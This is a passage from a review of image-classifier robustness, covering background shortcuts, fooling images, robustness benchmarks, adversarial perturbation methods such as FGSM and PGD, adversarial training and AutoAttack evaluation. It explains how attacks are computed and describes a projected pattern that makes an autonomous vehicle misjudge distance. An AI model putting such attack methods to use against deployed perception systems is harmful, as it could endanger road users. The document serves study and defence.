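Backgrounds also predicted the class when the object was gone. Networks trained and tested on photographs with the object removed scored about 40 to 50 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. However, some of the information came from the size of the removed area, since a network trained only on objects against black scored about 23 per cent on the background pictures, apparently by using this cue.

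For 87.5 per cent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network give the background's class instead of the object's. They searched for the most misleading backgrounds, so this figure does not measure how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error.

The best evidence that the background was a shortcut comes from retraining. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted into random scenes, so that the background no longer predicted the label. This network scored only 15 per cent on backgrounds alone, and it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained network on objects with random backgrounds. But it was less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

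People use the background too, especially when an object is blurred, so relying on it is not always a mistake. The more accurate ImageNet networks in the study were better both at classifying backgrounds alone and at naming objects in misleading scenes.

### How the mismatch affects newer models

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested whether accuracy falls gradually as the mismatch between an object and its scene grows. For example, a zebra in a kitchen is a larger mismatch than a zebra in a field of horses. They erased the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled in the gaps, and pasted in objects from other ImageNet classes.

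To rank the mismatches, they used the last layer of ten trained networks, which has one weight vector for each class. They treated two classes as similar if their vectors pointed in similar directions:

distance between classes i and j = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) ÷ (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

Here, uᵢ and uⱼ are the weight vectors of the two classes. The researchers put the distances from the ten networks on a common scale and averaged them. They then ranked each pasted object by the distance between its class and the class of the object it replaced.

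Accuracy fell steadily with the distance between object and background in all 35 models tested, including CLIP. It was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the worst-matched pairs than for the best-matched. The trend remained after accounting for the objects' size and position and the visibility of the pasted edges. The curve was different when distance was measured by word meaning, so the trend depends on which classes look alike to networks trained to classify pictures. For some backgrounds, mostly of human surroundings, accuracy was higher for less related objects.

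The vision transformer ViT-B/16 made some errors even when many patches contained evidence for the right object. The right label was among its top five in 98.7 per cent of these cases. Bersch and colleagues wrote a rule that sometimes replaced the model's first choice with its second, based partly on whether the evidence for the second choice was concentrated in one area. This raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but they chose the rule using the same pictures on which they measured the gain. Most of the decline with distance came instead from pictures in which few patches contained evidence for the object.

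### Confident labels for meaningless patterns

A network that relies on a few distinctive features can also find them where there is no object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce pictures that cause this error. The program randomly changes a picture and keeps the result if AlexNet gives it a higher probability for any class than the best picture so far. The researchers had hoped this search would produce recognisable pictures.

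When the program changed pixels independently, the results looked like noise. After 20,000 rounds, AlexNet gave the intended class a median probability of 21.59 per cent, although the probability was at least 99 per cent for 45 of the 1,000 classes. When the program instead changed a formula that generated regular patterns, the median was 88.11 per cent after 5,000 rounds, similar to that for real photographs.

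People would not recognise most of the patterns, but many contain a feature of the class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "remote control" has a grid of buttons, and the "starfish" has orange against the blue of water. Many patterns repeat the same feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the probability of that class slightly. This fits the idea that AlexNet adds up local evidence without checking whether the parts form a whole object.

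Nguyen and colleagues suggest another reason for the high probabilities. The network estimates p(y | x), the probability of label y given picture x, but not p(x), the probability of such a picture occurring. A pattern can therefore be very unlike any photograph and still be classified as a baseball, as long as it resembles the other classes even less.

They also tried giving the network a class for such pictures. After they retrained it with 9,000 of them labelled as fooling images, a new search found pictures to which it gave a median probability of only 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from a similar generator into the new class, so it had apparently learned the generator's style. The method failed completely with a smaller network for handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, the search still found unrecognisable patterns to which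 that network gave a probability of 99.99 per cent.

### ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet

Three collections have become standard tests of how well recognisers cope with unfamiliar pictures. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet's validation photographs with artificial damage. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, toys, embroidery and other representations of objects. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a collection of the same name, for which paid workers photographed household objects at home, with random instructions on how to turn the object, where to put it and where to stand.

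| Test | What varies | Contents | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather effects, and digital damage such as heavy compression | 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths | ResNet-50's errors were 76.7% of AlexNet's |
| ImageNet-R | Style and material | 30,000 pictures in 200 classes | ResNet-50's error rate was 63.9%, compared with 7.9% on photographs of the same classes |
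| ObjectNet | Rotation, background and viewpoint | 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet | Performance was 40–45% lower than on ImageNet |

The ImageNet-C score divides a network's error rate on each kind of image damage by AlexNet's, then averages the results, so that the hardest kinds do not dominate the average. By this measure, ResNet-50 made 23 per cent fewer errors than AlexNet. On undamaged photographs it made 45 per cent fewer. Much of the improvement therefore did not carry over to damaged pictures.

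Training ResNet-50 on ten times as many labelled pictures lowered its error rate on ImageNet-R by only about one percentage point. Training it on altered photographs worked better. A combination of two methods of altering them lowered the error rate to 53.2 per cent. One of these methods distorted the photographs by passing them through an image-processing network whose inner workings had been disturbed.

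### Larger models and larger collections

Newer networks do much better on some of these tests. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. Four of their six test categories were photographs they had altered, one with changed colours, two with different kinds of geometric overlay, and one with objects moved to artificial backgrounds. The other two were ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. They did not test ObjectNet.

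Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of pictures a model classified correctly before the change that it gets wrong afterward. They did not tailor the changes to any model, although the word "attack" may suggest it. The pictures in ImageNet-R have no matching original photographs, so they estimated its rate from the drop in accuracy relative to ordinary photographs of the same classes.

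On average, the rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the constants that training adjusts. These two figures overlap, because larger models usually train on more pictures. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data almost disappeared:

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training pictures) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

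This equation may understate the value of data, since the 36 models also differ in design and training method. Two versions of the model BEiTv2 allow a closer comparison. The one whose training included ImageNet's larger collection of 14 million pictures had an average rate of 20.1 per cent, compared with 25.4 per cent for the one trained only on the usual 1.2 million.

The largest DINOv2 model did best overall, with a rate of 10.3 per cent. It was trained on 142 million selected pictures, while the best SigLIP models needed about 155 times as many to come close. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful selection of training pictures can matter more than their number. The comparison does not prove this, because DINOv2 learns from pictures alone, whereas SigLIP also learns from their captions.

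Selecting training pictures may also create new weaknesses. Among four CLIP models of the same size, one trained on two billion filtered pictures did well on mild changes but had the highest rate, 87.7 per cent, under the heaviest circular overlay. The researchers suspect the filter removed photographs of partly hidden objects.

Progress on ImageNet-R is especially large. ResNet-50's first results correspond to an error rate of about 61 per cent, whereas EVA02-L-14, the best of those four CLIP models, had one of 6.3 per cent. On ImageNet-C, EVA02-L-14's error rate rose from 5.4 per cent with the mildest damage to 29.6 per cent with the most severe.

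### Better features or more familiar pictures

A network may score higher on an old test because it has learned better features, or because its training data now includes pictures like those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this problem when they introduced ImageNet-R. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures did better on it than others, but Instagram is full of drawings and toys, while ImageNet's collectors asked only for photographs. A cartoon lighthouse may therefore be out of distribution for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but not for the Instagram network.

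The newer results fit this objection. Zimmerli and colleagues found that extra training data was associated with a much steeper improvement on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. They suggest that large web collections contain many artistic pictures but few with the kinds of damage found in ImageNet-C.

Both explanations could be true, though. A network trained on both photographs and drawings of cats may learn to use the outline because the two kinds of image have little else in common. The more varied training would then have given it better features, which might also help with styles it was not trained on.

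In one experiment, Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs covered with geometric patterns, then tested it with a heavier pattern not used in training. It scored 87.2 per cent, about the same as the 86.5 per cent of a DINOv2 model without this special training. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 26.2 per cent, and six people each averaged above 93 per cent at every strength of the pattern. The specially trained network also handled new shapes and rotated patterns, but did much less well with new colours. Its high score therefore depended partly on having trained with similar colours, which a test with only the original colours would not have revealed.

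To tell the two explanations apart, a test would need to measure how closely its pictures resemble each model's training data. Searching for exact copies is a start, but it does not detect other photographs of objects in similar poses, such as chairs lying on their sides. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet picture so that others could find copies in training collections, and they forbade training on the pictures.

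A stronger test would train two otherwise identical models on equally large collections, one with drawings and one without. If the model trained without drawings did nearly as well on ImageNet-R, familiarity with drawings could not explain its score. Experimenters could also leave out only certain combinations, such as drawings of cats, while keeping photographs of cats and drawings of other animals. To recognize drawings of cats, the model would have to combine what it had learned from each. Geirhos and colleagues add that a good test needs a clear right answer and should be difficult for most current models.

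The 2026 experiment by Bersch and colleagues partly addresses whether models' accuracy comes from familiarity or from better features. Its objects and backgrounds come from ordinary ImageNet classes, but many of the combinations are unlikely to occur in any collection of photographs. The steady decline in accuracy in all 35 models suggests that training on huge collections has not removed the dependence on familiar surroundings. However, the researchers did not measure how often each combination occurred in the models' training data, so they could not determine how much familiarity and better features each contributed.

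## How adversarial perturbations are made, and how networks are trained against them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that a program computes to cause an error, unlike unusual poses and backgrounds, which cause errors unintentionally. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that deep networks are vulnerable to these perturbations and called the altered images adversarial examples.

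They started with a picture that the network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here, x is the picture, r is the change, f gives the network's label, and l is the chosen wrong label. The size of the change, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Finding an exact solution is usually too difficult, so Szegedy and colleagues used a program to reduce a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label.

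The search succeeded on every picture tested. It made AlexNet label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich", and across 64 examples the pixel values changed by an average of about 1.7 steps out of 255.

On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, computed changes averaging 0.058 made a small network misclassify every picture, while random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5 per cent of pictures.

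### A limit on the size of the change

Most later studies turn the problem around. They fix the largest change allowed and look for the one that does the most damage:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

L is the loss that training reduces, θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label, δ is the perturbation, and ε is the size limit. Raising the loss lowers the probability of the correct label. The threat model defines what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights.

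The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual limit for ImageNet is 4/255, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 96 to 104. All 150,528 red, green and blue values in the picture can change by up to this much at once, as long as each stays between 0 and 255.

Szegedy and colleagues used the L2 norm, which allows large changes to a few pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 3 would let an attacker turn three black pixels completely white, which the L-infinity limit of 4/255 forbids. But if the attacker spread the change evenly over the picture, each value could move by only about two steps out of 255.

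Both norms only roughly measure whether two pictures look the same to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change values along its edges by far more than four steps, though few people would notice. A limit can also be too loose. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every value by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier could name the object.

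### One step along the gradient

A fast way to find a harmful change is to use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. During training, the gradient shows how each weight affects the loss. The same calculation can show how each pixel value affects the loss while the weights stay fixed.

For a small change, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. Each term can be maximised separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε, and if gᵢ is negative, to lower it by ε. The size of gᵢ makes no difference to the choice, so the whole perturbation is

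δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation per picture. In their best-known example, it changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph of a panda without changing any pixel value by more than about one step out of 255.

The method is exact only if the network is linear, meaning that its scores are weighted sums of the pixel values. It often works on real networks even though they are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they are even less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions.

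### Why random noise does so little

A linear model shows why a computed change is so much more effective than noise of the same size. Suppose the model multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, then adds the products to get a score for how far "cat" is ahead of "dog".

To lower the score, an attacker reduces every value with a positive weight by 4/255 and raises every value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.000016, but they all push in the same direction:

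150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36

If the attacker instead decides by coin toss whether to raise or lower each value, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. They mostly cancel out, and what remains typically grows with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006

The computed change moves the score about 390 times as far as a typical random change. If "cat" started with a probability of 80 per cent, the computed change would lower it to 27 per cent, while a typical random change would leave it between 79.9 and 80.1 per cent. To match the computed change, each random change would have to be about 1,550 steps, six times the range of a pixel value.

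Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on ordinary digits and 99 per cent after a gradient-sign change with an ε of 0.25. This ε is much larger than 4/255, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay easy to read.

Strong enough noise can still cause errors. The noise that reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to chance in Geirhos's experiments was plainly visible, as is much of the noise in ImageNet-C. The calculation shows only that noise has little effect compared with an adversarial perturbation held to the same small limit.

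### Many small steps

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so a direction that raises the loss at first may soon stop doing so. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL)]

Here, xᵗ is the picture after t steps, and α is the step size. The projection, Π, brings any value that has gone beyond the limit back to it. (Despite the word "descent", the attack raises the loss.)

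If a pixel value may change by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale and each step changes it by 2, a value that starts at 100 might rise to 102, 104, 106 and then 108. A fifth step upwards would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the sign of its gradient then changes, the next step lowers it to 106.

PGD often starts from a random point within the limit, and different starting points lead to different perturbations. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several pictures and found that the final losses for any one picture were nearly the same. They concluded that PGD comes close to the worst that any gradient-based attack can do, although they acknowledged that rare, more damaging perturbations might exist.

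### What a perturbation changes

Tile shuffling moves the local evidence in a picture around, while an adversarial perturbation within 4/255 leaves every part in place but slightly changes the pixel values from which the network calculates that evidence.

Measured by the L-infinity norm, shuffling an image's tiles changes it far more than an adversarial perturbation does, because a white tile may land where a black one was. Yet the standard ResNet-50 in Burgert's study kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when the experimenters shuffled nine tiles, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 can lose all of its accuracy to adversarial perturbations that people barely see.

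A perturbation can mislead a network that adds up local evidence by shifting the evidence from every region slightly towards the same wrong class, much as the small changes in the linear model add up. It could also mislead a network that uses the arrangement of parts, because that network still has to detect the parts from the same pixel values. A successful attack therefore does not show that a network ignores their arrangement.

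### Attacks on other networks and physical patterns

An attacker does not always need the weights of the target network, because a perturbation computed for one network sometimes works on another. This is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer even between networks trained on separate sets of pictures.

In early experiments with digits, adversarial changes often transferred poorly between models. Changes computed for a network with 100 units in each hidden layer caused errors on 6.6 per cent of pictures in a network with 200 units per layer, and on 28.9 per cent in a linear classifier. Random noise almost twice as large caused errors on 0 and 5 per cent respectively. The changes were the smallest that worked on the first network, so larger ones would probably have transferred more often.

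In a physical attack, someone who paints or projects a pattern onto an object cannot control each pixel in the camera's picture, but can make the pattern as visible as they like. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

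The system used stereo cameras, which estimate distance by finding the same point in a left and a right picture. The farther the point has shifted between the two, the closer it is. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repetition causes trouble. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, the cost C of matching a point at a shift of d is almost the same at many other shifts:

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), for any whole number n

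The program then has several equally good matches, each of which implies a different distance.

Repetition alone does not always fool the model. In one *DepthVanish* test, a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away, and the model estimated 7.1 metres. The patch's edges and surroundings may have helped the model find the right match. The Florida team reports that a small pattern can cause errors if it is in the right place, and that ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause similar errors.

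Unlike the other weaknesses in this section, this one involves a pattern that is easy to see, causes errors in distance instead of labels, and comes from an ambiguity in stereo matching that also affects traditional algorithms. Rampazzi's team therefore changed how the algorithms and models handle repeated patterns instead of just training them on more examples.

### Training on the altered pictures

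The main defence against small perturbations is adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures that an attack has already altered. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a minimisation around the attacker's maximisation:

minimise over θ the average of [maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ]

For each batch of photographs, the program first runs an attack on the network with its current weights. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs, which keep their correct labels. For the next batch, it computes a new attack using the updated weights.

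Danskin's theorem supports this procedure. It implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for these networks, partly because the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily in Mądry's experiments.

Training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on attacked pictures. In Goodfellow's experiments with digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4 per cent of pictures altered by a gradient-sign attack. Training on noise of the same maximum size as the attack left the error rate at 86 to 90 per cent, while training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures lowered it to 17.9 per cent.

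Adversarial training also helps against random perturbations. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks on whether an attack could find any harmful perturbation and how often the label stayed correct under random ones. Adversarial training generally improved both, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. Methods designed for random perturbations preserved more of that accuracy but gave less protection against attacks.

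The attack used in training has to be strong enough. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks and a limit of 8/255. The networks learned to cope with the narrow range of changes these attacks produce, but had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD worked better, but only for networks with enough capacity. Some small networks that could learn from ordinary pictures gave every picture the same label after PGD training.

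After ordinary training, Mądry's large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 45.8 per cent of pictures perturbed by the strongest attack tested.

### Why weak attacks give misleading scores

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack, so a weak attack makes the network look better. The table shows how much the robust accuracy of Mądry's adversarially trained network depends on the attack.

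| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD, computed for an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| 7-step PGD, computed for another adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| One gradient-sign step, computed for the network itself | 56.1% |
| 7-step PGD, computed for the network itself | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD, computed for the network itself | 45.8% |

Even PGD can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Suppose a network gives its top three classes scores of 1,000, 600 and 200. Softmax gives the first class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the network's scores by 100 would leave every label unchanged but make the gradient nonzero.

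Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, addressed this with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. For a correctly classified picture, it is

loss = −(z₁ − z₂) ÷ (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores. In the example, it equals −400 ÷ 800, or −0.5, and dividing all the scores by 100 makes no difference. The attack raises this value towards zero, where the correct class loses its lead.

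They also replaced PGD's fixed step size, which can make the attack stall. Their version starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best picture found so far.

AutoAttack, their standard test, combines four attacks. Two are versions of this improved PGD, one with the usual loss and one with a variant of the new loss that aims at particular wrong labels. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

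Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks whose answers involved no randomness. For all but one, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. One network scored 89.48 per cent against the improved PGD with the usual loss and 0 per cent against the version with the new loss. The robust accuracy of Mądry's published network fell only from a reported 47.04 per cent to 44.04.

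An AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find perturbations that its four attacks missed. Mathematical proofs can provide a lower bound for some networks. One network for handwritten digits scored 93.96 per cent under AutoAttack and had a proven lower bound of 93.32 per cent, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Croce and Hein note that networks with proven bounds were not yet competitive on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10 when the allowed changes were large.

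### The most robust ImageNet networks

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists a ResNet-50 that, without adversarial training, classified 76.5 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly but none under attack.

Adversarially trained networks now do far better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four strong ones with people. The best was Swin-L, a large vision transformer that computes attention within small windows. It correctly classified 79.7 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet photographs without an attack and 62.3 per cent under AutoAttack at 4/255. An attacker could therefore change the label of a little over a fifth of the photographs that the network normally got right.

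*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0 per cent, the highest score found for this limit. RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack, does not include that result. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the ranking's top ImageNet entry as a Swin-L with MeanSparse, an adjustment made after training. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024.

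| Adversarially trained network | No attack | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from 2019 | 63.4% | 27.6% | Croce and Hein |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% | Bunzel |
| ViT-g/14 (vision transformer) | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the test photographs were not always the same. Wang and colleagues list Swin-L at 78.9 and 59.6 per cent on a sample of 5,000. With only 1,000 photographs, chance can easily shift a score by two or three percentage points. Wang and colleagues' own network leads by too much for chance to explain.

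The ViT-g/14 has about a billion weights and was trained on more than a billion captioned pictures. Adversarial training at that scale would normally take too much computation, since every attack step requires another pass through the network. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. They reduced the computation by using small pictures and two-step attacks for most of the training, and larger pictures and three-step attacks at the end. It still took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous best network.

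Larger and more varied training data seems to help by itself. When Wang and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on a larger collection for the same number of steps, its accuracy rose from 54.7 to 56.1 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack and from 74.8 to 75.8 per cent on ordinary photographs.

These scores apply to one kind of change. The ViT-g/14 was trained only against L-infinity attacks, yet it scored 70.4 per cent under an L2 limit of 2 and 46.7 per cent under an L1 limit of 75, which restricts the sum of all the changes. Robustness to one kind of perturbation therefore carries over to others, but not always fully.

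### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training often leave out how accurate a comparable network would be without it. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The 30 ImageNet networks averaged 73.1 per cent accuracy on unaltered photographs, 8.5 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same design. The best ordinary network scored 91.0 per cent.

Comparing networks of the same design gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers scores than comparing against the best ordinary network, which may also be larger or have better training data. But the same-design comparison still relies on published scores from networks with different training recipes. The individual differences ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

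On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the average loss was 7.9 points for networks that had an exact match in design. Mądry's network lost the same amount in 2017. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the corresponding loss was 14.0 points.

Newer robust networks are more accurate on ordinary photographs. Their average accuracy on ImageNet rose from 62.6 per cent for networks published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent for those from 2024, partly because researchers moved to better designs. The most accurate of the 30 robust ImageNet networks that Bunzel examined was still 9.5 percentage points behind the best ordinary network. Wang's ViT-g/14, which Bunzel did not examine, is 7.1 points behind.

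## Why small perturbations work, and whether robust networks categorise as people do

Thousands of tiny changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in a network's scores, as the linear example showed. This explains how a small perturbation can change a label, but not why training makes networks so sensitive, or why a perturbation computed for one network often works on another. One possible explanation is that the training pictures contain patterns that predict the label but that small changes to the pixels can reverse. Another is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

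### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and each feature f is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if its sign tends to match the label's:

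average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is also robust if it still tends to match after the most harmful change an attacker may make:

average of [lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but not under attack. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 on cats and −0.3 on dogs. If an attacker can shift it by 0.1 towards the wrong animal, the averages become 0.2 and −0.2, and the feature still indicates the right one. With a shift of 0.5, they become −0.2 and 0.2, so the feature is now evidence for the wrong animal.

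Ordinary training does not penalise the use of such features. It does not favour ears over a faint pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which the measurements for each class follow a bell curve. When the measurements vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its class average divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Another averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The faint measurement alone would identify 98 per cent of the animals, compared with 84 per cent for the other, and it gets 40 times the weight. A typical cat scores

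1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5

If an attacker lowers both measurements by 0.2, the score becomes

1 × 0.8 + 40 × (−0.1) = −3.2

and the classifier answers "dog". Nothing is wrong with this classifier, which makes the best possible use of the data. In this model, adversarial training has the same effect as overestimating how much each measurement varies. That reduces the weight of the faint measurement most, and makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered animals. Real networks also lose some ordinary accuracy when they become robust.

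### Training on robust features alone

To test whether the training pictures are responsible, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each training picture, say a ship, they took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last layer before the class scores responded almost as it did to the ship. They labelled the adjusted picture "ship". It should contain the features the robust network uses to recognise ships, while anything left over from the random picture is unrelated to the label.

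They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they built a second set of pictures using an ordinary network instead of a robust one. The table shows accuracy on the original test pictures. An L2 limit of 0.5 is small. If the change is spread evenly, each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values can change by about 2.3 steps out of 255.

| Training | No attack | L2 limit 0.25 | L2 limit 0.5 |
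|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures built with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training pictures made the new network much more robust, so ordinary training does not inevitably produce vulnerable networks. But the new network was still far less robust than the one used to build those pictures.

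Later tests showed a larger gap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that such networks have only limited robustness under AutoAttack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), measuring robust accuracy with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Adversarial training gave 61.6 per cent, while ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures gave 2.0 per cent. They found that the rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features, which would explain much of the difference.

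### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

In their other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the perturbations themselves contain useful information. They chose a wrong class for each training picture, perturbed the picture within an L2 limit of 0.5 so that an ordinary network would give it that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that people would still call a cat might now be labelled "deer".

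In one version, the wrong class was random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so all the cats were labelled "deer" and all the dogs "frog". The experimenters trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
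| Perturbed, random wrong label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the networks had learned something about ordinary pictures from labels that all looked wrong. The ImageNet scores are harder to judge because dogs account for 118 of the 203 classes in the nine groups. If the test included every photograph in those classes, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent.

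The version with the next class as label gives the clearer evidence. A network that learned from what people can see would call an unaltered cat a deer, but the CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label for 43.7 per cent of the test pictures and the next class for only 16.2 per cent. When the experimenters computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, a network trained on the resulting pictures gave the correct label for 5.8 per cent and the next class for 65.5 per cent. Small perturbations cannot change the robust network's features much, so the visible cat was the best available evidence for the label "deer".

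Random labels allow a different explanation, which Goh (2019) tested in *Robust Feature Leakage*. When labels are random, visible features are initially unrelated to them, so even slightly strengthening a deer's brown colour, for example, would make that colour predict "deer". A simple classifier that could use only ten robust features reached 23.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label pictures, but 6.8 per cent, below chance, after training on the pictures labelled with the next class. Visible features therefore explain some of the result with random labels, but Goh found no sign that they explain the result with next-class labels.

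If non-robust features are properties of the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, which would explain why perturbations made for one network can also fool others. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the pictures labelled with the next class, then trained five network designs on them. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

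### Perturbations that contain nothing useful

Nakkiran (2019) replied, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, that some perturbations merely exploit mistakes in one network. To find them, Nakkiran searched for changes that would fool a particular ResNet-18 but leave ten similar networks with the correct answer:

minimise L(f, x, wrong class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct class)

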